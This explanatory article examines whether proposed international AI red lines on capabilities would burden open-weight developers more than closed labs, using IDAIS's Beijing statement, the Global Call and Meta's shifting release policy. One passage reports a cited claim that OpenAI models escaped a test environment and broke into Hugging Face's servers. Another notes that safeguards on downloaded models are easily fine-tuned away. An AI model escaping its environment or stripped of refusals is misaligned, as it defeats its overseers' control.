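# Do AI capability prohibitions favour closed frontier labs? The open-weight developers' objection and the replies to it

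## Open weights, closed models and capability prohibitions

Red lines for artificial intelligence (AI) are prohibitions, proposed or agreed between states, on AI behaviours, uses or capabilities that the prohibitions' supporters consider unacceptable. Scientists, former heads of government and campaign groups have pressed for such lines since 2024. Several of their proposals would forbid models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download object that these limits would burden mainly them and would leave the most advanced AI to the few companies that do not release their strongest models for download, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

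### What a download changes

A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The weights then contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run or modify the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps that file. Users send their requests to the developer's machines, or a partner's, and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its output, watch accounts for suspicious patterns and ban people. These measures are safeguards. The developer can also switch the model off entirely. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a US government directive in June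 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware, without an account or monitoring. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on examples they choose, to make it a customer-service assistant or a hacking tool. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that removing the safeguards takes little expertise or money. Thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models already circulate on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Each is a derivative model, made by modifying another developer's weights. The original developer can delete its own file but cannot shut off the copies that others have made.

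In July 2026, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and 22 other companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights. The letter acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It also says that the same freedom lets businesses keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and avoid dependence on a single supplier.

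People often loosely call open-weight models "open source". In software, that term implies that outsiders get what they need to study a program and rebuild it. For an AI model, they would need the weights, the training code and a good account of the training data, but many developers publish only the weights. Users can then run and alter the model but cannot find out what it learned from, so "open-weight" is the more exact term. According to the OECD article *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) had open weights in 2025.

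The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, a delay known as the open-closed lag. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put the lag at roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Later releases gave mixed evidence, with the Chinese company DeepSeek closing the gap and Meta's Llama 4 falling short of expectations. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The signatories of the Nvidia letter want governments to keep it legal as a general technique.

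### Forbidding a use and forbidding a capability

A use prohibition applies to what a person or state does with a model, whatever the model is able to do. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). An army that launched a major operation with no human involved in the decision would breach that understanding, but the company that built the model would not, whether the army had downloaded the model or rented it.

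A capability prohibition applies to the model itself. If the rule is that no AI system may be able to carry out a damaging cyberattack on its own, a model can violate it before anyone has attacked anything, and the obvious party to hold responsible is whoever built or distributed the model. The dispute over open weights is almost entirely about capability prohibitions, because they make developers answerable for what other people could do with a model.

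### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

On 10 and 11 March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists from China and the West, convened in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computer science, took part. The result was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has five red lines:

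- No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans have expressly agreed to it and help.
- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
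- No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

Three of the five prohibitions concern what a system is *able* to do. The weapons prohibition comes close, since it concerns what the system enables other people to do. Only the prohibition on power seeking plainly concerns what the system does.

To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted governments to start registering models and training runs immediately if they exceeded certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration should give the authorities "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Developers would have to demonstrate, by rigorous testing or even mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross a line. Access to global markets would depend on a country's rules passing an international audit.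 The statement did not mention open weights, but the levers would work very differently on open and closed models. A government can stop the distribution of a closed model at any time by ordering one company to end it, but it has to act before release to stop the distribution of an open-weight model.

The statement was not binding. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials on the second day and that the officials were enthusiastic.

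The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits manage it, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. It had over 200 signatories at its launch and has since passed 300. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They also want all providers of advanced AI to be held to the same thresholds.

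The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, according to its accompanying questions and answers. These do give examples, divided into "uses" (what people may do with AI), such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI, and "behaviors" (what AI systems can do). One of the behaviour examples would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents" capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. Another would prohibit developing systems that nobody could shut down immediately after losing control of them. Read literally, both would cause difficulty for anyone who publishes a sufficiently capable model, because the publisher can neither control what happens to downloaded copies nor shut them all down. The organisers may not have intended that reading, and the examples are illustrations rather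 than draft treaty text.

The signatories come from both closed and open-weight developers. Individual staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies did. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, signed as an organisation. Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face are not on the list.

### No agreement by December 2026

Less than a month before the deadline, governments had not agreed on red lines, and the officials who wanted a common framework were still asking for talks to start. The organisers' timetable had always been less ambitious than their main demand. They hoped that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or willing ministers would launch them with a joint statement.

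In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines and complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Türk saw this concentration of power as a reason to have red lines, although open-weight developers give it as a reason against capability limits. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November as a diplomatic statement, opens with a shared commitment to AI that is safe and "widely available to all". On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls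 for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) added that he wanted them to develop it within a year. A week later the British government announced that it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester" accord on keeping AI under human control. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted in *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* that this remained a British proposal.

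The United States was the largest obstacle. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* reports that the US delegate, Michael Kratsios, "totally" rejected global governance of AI at the February summit in India. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump in November opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Washington did agree in September to hold a regular dialogue with Beijing on advanced AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the dialogue is only a forum for talks, and the two presidents' understanding on military decisions was not included in any written statement.

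Prohibitions on use have hardly fared better. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, after years of UN discussions on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, states meeting in Geneva in November gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord and did not commit to binding rules. The objection from open-weight developers therefore cannot be the only thing holding up an international limit on AI.

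### One clause and three developers

With no draft treaty to argue over, it helps to have a sentence on the table. Suppose that states adopted the following clause, which is invented:

> No developer may make available a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in producing a pandemic pathogen.

This is a capability prohibition, and it is release-neutral on its face, meaning the same test applies to open-weight and closed models. A court would want several of its words defined. "Substantial", for example, needs a baseline, because textbooks and search engines help too. In debates about AI risk, the baseline is existing tools and information, and the risk that a release adds to it is called marginal risk.

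Another hypothetical case involves three developers. Developer A trains a model with enough knowledge of virology to be dangerous. A keeps the weights private, trains the model to refuse dangerous virology requests, filters its answers and closes the accounts of people who keep probing. Developer B trains a model with the same knowledge and the same refusals, but publishes the weights. Developer C downloads B's model, fine-tunes it to remove the refusals and publishes the result under a new name.

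A's model refuses to help an untrained person with a pathogen, and if somebody finds a way around the refusal, A can fix its service. B's model, as released, also refuses. C's model helps, so C has broken the clause. Whether B has broken it too depends on what "a model" means. B complied if the term means the product as released, including its refusals. But if it means the weights and everything that a modest effort can draw out of them, B was in breach from the day of publication, and C only exposed the breach.

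Open-weight developers fear the stricter reading. They argue that they cannot control what others do with published weights, so a capability prohibition exposes them to liability for changes that strangers make. A closed lab with an equally capable model can comply through filters and account controls, so even a rule worded identically for both would favour the closed lab. Supporters of red lines agree that developers lose control of published weights, but conclude that this makes it most important to prohibit dangerous models that nobody can recall.

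### What the objectors were answering

Hardly anyone has made this objection to an international treaty, because there is no such treaty yet. Meta, Mistral and French public bodies have mostly been responding to American and European policy. The signatories of the Nvidia letter asked American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the French National Assembly in May 2026 that European regulation was too "heavy", according to CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge*. On another occasion, he accused American competitors of stoking fear to win rules that would cement their dominance, according to PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation*, which relayed the remarks from the broadcaster franceinfo. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, warned in *Dependence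 Day?* of a serious threat to open-source AI, but it was writing about the US restriction on Anthropic's models in June. The heads of Meta and Nvidia have wanted to press ahead while executives at other companies urged a slowdown, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

These statements are good evidence of what the objectors think about regulation in general, but weaker evidence of how any of them would respond to a narrow international ban, such as one on AI help with pandemic pathogens. President Emmanuel Macron told the Barbados summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security as a condition of market access, so his government does not reject international rules as such.

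None of the three appears to have answered the Global Call in public. In *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, published when the Call appeared, Jackson (2025) noted that Meta, OpenAI and Google had all resisted government rules before, but she reported no response from Meta to the Call. The nearest thing to a reply at the UN was a speech at its Open Source Week in 2026 by Yann LeCun, who had by then left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. Belshaw (2026) transcribed the speech in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun argued that people in industry and academia had greatly overstated the danger of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes, and he compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century. He did not mention the Call. He was arguing against the view that AI is too dangerous for open access and that governments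 should therefore ban open-source models, which is much broader than anything the Call's signatories have asked for.

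## Why open-source advocates say a capability rule burdens them more

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that developers' loss of control over published weights makes open-weight models harder to keep safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Open-source advocates start from the same loss of control but conclude that a rule about capabilities would treat them unfairly. Their reasoning is scattered over essays, press statements and social media posts, but in order it runs like this:

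1. A capability prohibition judges a model by what people can make it do, even if the developer trained it to refuse.
2. A developer that keeps the weights can still prevent misuse by filtering answers, monitoring accounts, banning users and withdrawing the model.
3. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for the copies that others have downloaded.
4. The same capability can therefore be lawful in a closed model and unlawful in an open-weight one.
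5. So the rule burdens open-weight developers more, and in time only closed firms will be able to offer the most capable models.

The policy writer Ben Brooks made a full version of this case in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He concedes that open-weight models are easier to misuse, but argues that licensing, export controls and vague liability rules favour closed developers even if they never mention open weights. A company with custody of its model can comply with them more easily.

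### Three ways to test the same model

Open and closed developers differ in what they can control before and after release, but whether a prohibition burdens them unequally depends on how its wording requires a model to be judged. Under the invented clause on pandemic pathogens, a court could test the three developers' models (A's closed one, B's open-weight one and C's copy of B's without the refusals) in at least three ways.

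| What the court tests | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as the developer released it | Complies | Complies | Breach |
| What members of the public can get out of it with the access they have | Complies while its safeguards hold | Breach | Breach |
| What the weights can do without refusals or filters, whoever holds them | Breach | Breach | Breach |

Only the test of public access produces the result that open-weight developers fear. If a court examines the bare weights instead, a closed lab is as liable as an open-weight developer, and monitoring accounts is no defence. Parts of the scientists' 2024 Beijing statement come close to the bare-weights test, since they would forbid systems that are *able* to do certain things. Read literally, they would stop a closed lab from running such a system at all.

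The advocates can reply that governments and companies already judge models by access in practice. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes how Anthropic in April 2026 restricted Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to approved security partners. About 50 of them used it to flag more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic could put a dangerous capability to use because it controlled who had access, which a developer that publishes weights cannot do. Public access is also the most natural test for a legislator who cares about harm, because harm depends on what people can actually do.

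Advocates somewhat overstate how well closed labs control their models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also cites OpenAI's admission in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. That escape happened during an internal evaluation, so it is weak evidence of whether filters and bans stop malicious customers. The fraudulent accounts are better evidence because account monitoring is meant to catch them.

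Open-weight models also have some controls. Many businesses rent them from a cloud company instead of running them on their own machines, and Stout argues that whoever provides access is often best placed to detect and stop abuse. A host can filter answers and close accounts much as A does. But someone who wants help with a pathogen can choose a host that does not filter, or download the weights. B therefore loses control over the users the clause is meant to stop.

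### Legal risk after release

Even a developer that wants to comply may not know where the limit is. In its order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI, the US government asks developers for up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before wider release. R&D World reports that coverage depends on a model's cyber capability, which the government measures with a classified benchmark, and that the order lets the administration define which models it covers. The review is voluntary, so a developer that guesses wrong faces no penalty. Under a binding prohibition, a developer could break the law by exceeding a score it had no way to check.

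A limit that follows the most advanced models would also be hard to define. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Brooks also worries about fixed thresholds. Several American states have considered or passed rules that exempt models below a certain cost or amount of computing power. He calls the result a "regulatory cliff" because an open-weight developer is exempt until its model improves past an arbitrary number, and then faces liability with no clear way to comply. Courts and agencies would have to judge its conduct by standards of reasonable care that closed labs had largely shaped.

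A closed developer faces the same unclear threshold, but it can launch cautiously, watch what users do and tighten safeguards, whereas an open-weight developer has to get the decision right at release.

If a stranger removes the refusals from a developer's open-weight model, a rule could hold the stranger alone responsible, or both of them. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how small changes in wording can affect a developer's duties. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), amendments limited key duties to models "controlled by the developer", and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, cited this as a response to the open-source community's concerns. Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, still objected to the requirement that developers be capable of a "full shutdown". She argued that few businesses would build on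 a model that might stop working. Her objection is strong if the duty covers every copy, but if it covers only the copies a developer controls, a business that has downloaded the model can keep using it.

The hardest problem for B is correcting a breach. Suppose that A's and B's models both pass a safety test in March, and that in June someone discovers a way to get pathogen instructions out of either. A blocks the method the same afternoon. B can publish a corrected version, but the March copies still work. The clause forbids developers to "make available" a dangerous model, so whether B is now breaking the law depends on whether those words describe a single act in March or something B is still doing in June. Under a clause that required only reasonable care before publication, B would not be in breach.

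A rule can also give a developer a legal way to remedy a violation that it cannot fix technically. An article in Just Security proposes admitting Chinese models to the American market only after testing them for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control, and removing them if later testing finds a flaw. B could obey a removal order by taking down its file, and commercial hosts could stop offering the model. Private copies would remain, so B would avoid punishment but the public would not be fully protected.

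### How uncertainty can deter a release

A developer may decide not to publish a model even if it would probably win in court. In an invented example, B's lawyers see a 5% chance of a $200 million penalty, which is an expected cost of $10 million. Because B gives its weights away, the release may earn less than that, in which case it makes commercial sense to keep the model private. A has revenue to set against the same risk and can reduce the risk further at any time. A vague prohibition could therefore shrink the supply of open-weight models even if nobody is prosecuted.

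Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, described a similar effect on 17 July 2026, in one of the most quoted remarks in the dispute. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just presented Kimi K3, a model that approached the best American systems, and had promised to publish its weights. Ball posted six observations about it on X. LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* presented one of them as a recommendation: Washington did not need to ban open source, because agencies could issue soft law (guidance without binding force) and create enough regulatory risk to make companies back off.

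Ball's original post, reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *On Kimi K3*, gives a different impression. Ball introduced the passage as a guess about what the Trump administration would eventually decide was its best strategy. He was writing about companies that *use* Chinese open-weight models, and his example was a Federal Reserve bulletin warning of possible backdoors. Such a warning "needn't be that well justified", he wrote, to make regulated firms stay away. He added that the government would probably not want to scare the big cloud companies out of hosting the models, since startups would then turn to less reputable hosts. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Ball later called this a prediction and not a recommendation. The post mostly supports him, although people understandably took it as advice because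 some of it was worded as instructions ("You just need to direct every agency").

Ball was discussing pressure on the customers of Chinese companies, for reasons that had as much to do with trade as with safety, so his post is weak evidence about how an international capability prohibition would affect a developer in Paris or California. But the same mechanism would apply. If banks and hospitals avoid open-weight models because their lawyers are nervous, developers have less reason to publish them.

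The White House had already considered a stronger measure, according to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes. A draft order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked the order. Mowshowitz thinks it would have amounted to a ban on hosting, even though the models would have stayed legal.

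### Who would have the most capable models

Brooks wrote his essay shortly after OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in five years. Two days after that release, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private. Brooks saw an unspoken agreement forming among American companies to publish weaker models and charge for access to their best ones. He feared legislation would make this arrangement permanent and leave businesses and public agencies renting an essential technology from a few firms, which he called "digital feudalism". By his count, developers had already shared 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Under a strict capability rule, developers could keep adapting only weaker models in this way.

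Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones. Someone who uses a model through a company's service can see its answers but cannot examine the weights that produced them, and the company can change or withdraw the model during an experiment. Brooks adds that auditors and regulators who have the weights can look for hidden faults, such as a backdoor that inserts insecure code.

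Closed labs could meet part of this need by giving outsiders access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. That would help with auditing but would do little for a university group the company had not invited.

Amodei's essay also drew the complaint that his whole programme suited closed labs. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The Spanish technology site Xataka reported that the plan also included capability checkpoints, where any model that reached a certain level would have to be certified as aligned, meaning that it reliably behaved as intended. Xataka argued that a closed developer could obtain the certificate because it controls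 every copy of its model, while an open-weight developer could not, because anyone can remove the safeguards. The site also objected that the American labs would negotiate limits binding on companies that had no part in the talks, such as Mistral.

An open-weight developer could meet some of the requirements of a capability rule. An evaluator can work inside Mistral as easily as inside Anthropic, and can test a model before its weights go online. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, all of which an open-weight developer could carry out before publication. But the developer could not meet a checkpoint that required a model's certificate to remain accurate for every modified copy.

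Some advocates of open weights accept checks before release. Brooks would, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations, share the findings with government institutes and document why they decided to publish. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that labs wanting an antitrust exemption should have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal works only if some models are both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute concedes that this range may be narrow.

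Brooks would also allow governments to restrict a model whose risk is unacceptable and cannot be reduced at lower cost. A ban limited to pandemic pathogens might meet that condition. In August 2025 he thought the evidence was far from meeting it, since even the best models gave malicious users only "negligible advantages". Eight months later Mythos found thousands of software flaws, so his judgement of the danger needs updating, at least for cyberattacks, but his point about custody does not depend on that judgement.

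### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies turn rules meant to protect the public into protection for themselves. Critics accuse closed labs of promoting fears about AI because the resulting laws would remove their free competitors. The most prominent of these critics is David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he warned of controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Two days after Ball's post, he named OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly that wanted the government to eliminate open-source competition. According to LeMagIT, he also argued that making policy through manufactured doubt weakens the rule of law and invites later abuse against anyone.

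Sacks's complaint about manufactured doubt is sound regardless of what Ball intended, because a company cannot challenge a justification that nobody has properly stated. Stout similarly calls such a policy protectionism without the usual burden of proof. The accusation against the two labs is weaker, because Sacks treated one employee's prediction as the whole industry's plan, and OpenAI soon signed the July letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign, which added to the suspicion that it was using safety to protect its business.

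Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. He admitted that banning Chinese open-weight models would shield American labs from competition, but denied that this was his aim. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such a testing rule formally treats open and closed models alike, but its effect on open-weight developers would depend on whether testers left a model's refusals in place or first tried to remove them.

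Anthropic's defenders also point to the exemptions it has supported. According to a post on X defending the company, archived by the newsletter The Code, SB 53, a later California law, had a $500 million threshold to spare smaller developers, and stricter tests for the most advanced models would help challengers, including those with open weights. Amodei also says the technology itself concentrates power. He told Fortune (2026) that powerful models take enormous amounts of computing to train and run, so open weights only partly solve the problem. Brooks likewise accepts that few companies may be able to afford frontier models, and that fewer still may want to give them away.

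These replies answer the accusation about motives better than the argument about burdens. An exemption helps an open-weight developer only while its models are too small or too weak for the rule to cover, and Brooks's complaint is about what happens when they improve. A rule can also favour closed firms even if everyone who wrote it acted in good faith.

In thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress whose full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. The first analysis he saw conceded that the bill would not kill open source, but still called it awful because a regulator could move the thresholds. Mowshowitz replies that the critics' demands are impossible to satisfy, because no law can let people publish any model and also prevent catastrophic misuse. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects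 every limit, but it does not answer a developer who would accept a limit if the legislature fixed it in advance, so that an official could not lower it after the weights are public.

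## Meta and the American companies that defend open weights

Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023 and became the best-known American company to publish its weights. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has defended openness for much the same reasons since 2024, but the company has changed its position several times on which models to open.

### From Llama to Muse

Zuckerberg made his case in a July 2024 essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected open AI models to overtake closed ones, as Linux, a free operating system, had overtaken the closed versions of Unix. He argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and would be safer, partly because outsiders could examine them. He also argued that if everyone had models of similar quality, governments and large institutions could keep criminals in check because they have more computing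 power. Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Columbia Journalism Review noted that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud business of its own, so it stood to gain from a free model that other companies' clouds could host.

A year later, Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act. Companies that signed could expect more legal certainty, and those that refused could expect more inspections. OpenAI said it would sign. The reasons Kroet quotes for Meta's refusal had nothing to do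 with open weights, although the split between the two companies looks like the pattern open-weight advocates complain of. Kaplan warned that the Code would slow frontier AI in Europe and hurt European companies that build on it, an objection that a closed lab could also have made.

Twelve days after the refusal, Zuckerberg qualified his 2024 position. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) as widely as possible, but he expected new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without the weights. Meta cited safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. People could use the model in Meta's apps, and selected partners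 could try it through a private service. Fortune (2026) considered this even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would include open models too.

By July Meta was competing on price. Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" for Muse Spark 1.1 against OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, according to Fortune (2026). He complained that other labs had very high margins. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. The 2024 reassurance that giving models away cost Meta no sales no longer applied to the models it was selling.

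Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It has 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and an Apache 2.0 licence, which imposes few conditions on users, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026). Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. The company also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) describes as Meta's most advanced model on the market. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed for reasons of security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Brooks had criticised OpenAI for much the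 same arrangement.

Muse Spark Open came with more conditions than Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model. DeepSeek's licences have no such revenue limit. The condition gives Meta some control over the model after release, because Meta can sue a cloud company that ignores the licence, but it is very unlikely to find an anonymous person who downloads the model to misuse it.

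Throughout, Zuckerberg maintained that AI is safer and fairer when many people have it. Outsiders can't easily tell how far commercial interests influenced which of Meta's own models he applied this view to. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and a company that is behind loses less by giving a model away. But Meta also reports that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, which could explain part of the six-month delay. If safety was the reason, Meta has accepted that a developer should hold back some models, at least until it has done more work on them. In that case, it differs from supporters of red lines mainly over who should decide which models to hold back. Meta tests its models against thresholds in its own safety framework, and Zuckerberg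 has given the company's independent directors the power to approve the criteria for release.

### Zuckerberg on restricting capabilities

Zuckerberg announced that power for the directors in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on the day of the Glimmer release. The essay also contains Meta's most direct criticism of capability limits. He argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to "centralization and lack of checks and balances", so governments should be extremely careful about it, especially if other countries restrict less. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, they would use it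 to repair their systems.

The comparison works for contests in which both sides can use the same tool against each other. It is much weaker for a pandemic pathogen, because having an equally capable model does not stop an infection. Zuckerberg treats biology separately and with more caution. He writes that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and that there is little history from which to judge the risk. He wants labs to keep reducing that risk in their models, while governments control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but the first example could be the pandemic that a prohibition is meant to prevent.

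In his plea for lower American barriers, he mostly complains that American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones do and asks Washington to protect distillation. Lawmakers could satisfy him on both points and still adopt the pathogen clause. He also warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. That warning is more relevant to the clause, since a mandatory safety test takes time. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* observes that flexible American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

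Zuckerberg also wants personal AI agents to have a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user does. This would make closed models a little more like open-weight ones, because Meta could no longer monitor those conversations for misuse. Such monitoring is one of the main safeguards that closed models have. Trained refusals would still work, and users could not remove them without access to the weights.

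### The argument of the July letter

Meta was among the first signatories of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3 prompted renewed calls in Washington to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the effort, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US from banning or limiting open weights in the name of safety.

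Nvidia's letter first argues that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open-weight model without training one themselves or paying a frontier lab's prices for every task. It recommends saving the most powerful models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised ones for everything else. If that is right, a prohibition confined to the most dangerous capabilities would leave most of the benefit intact. It would do more harm where a dangerous capability is hard to separate from a useful one. For example, a model that helps a company find and fix flaws in its software can also help a thief find them.

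Open weights should also increase competition, both among developers and among the companies that sell chips, hosting and applications. Seven companies, six of them signatories of the letter, hosted Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, so customers could compare prices for the same model. But published weights do not guarantee an open market, because Meta's licence requires any host with more than $20 million in revenue to reach an agreement with Meta first. Competition among developers is harder to achieve, since somebody still has to pay for the training.

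The argument about customer control is more convincing, because a business with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the developer decides. Anthropic's customers had no such protection during the June shutdown. But this protects only the copy a customer already has. Companies that had built on Llama could keep running it in April 2026, but they could not make Meta publish Muse Spark.

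The signatories concede that releasing weights brings "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them. They reply that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'. Even if openness helps defenders more than attackers, that addresses only the worry about computer security. They do not mention biological or chemical weapons, although the scientists in Beijing had made weapons of mass destruction one of their five red lines.

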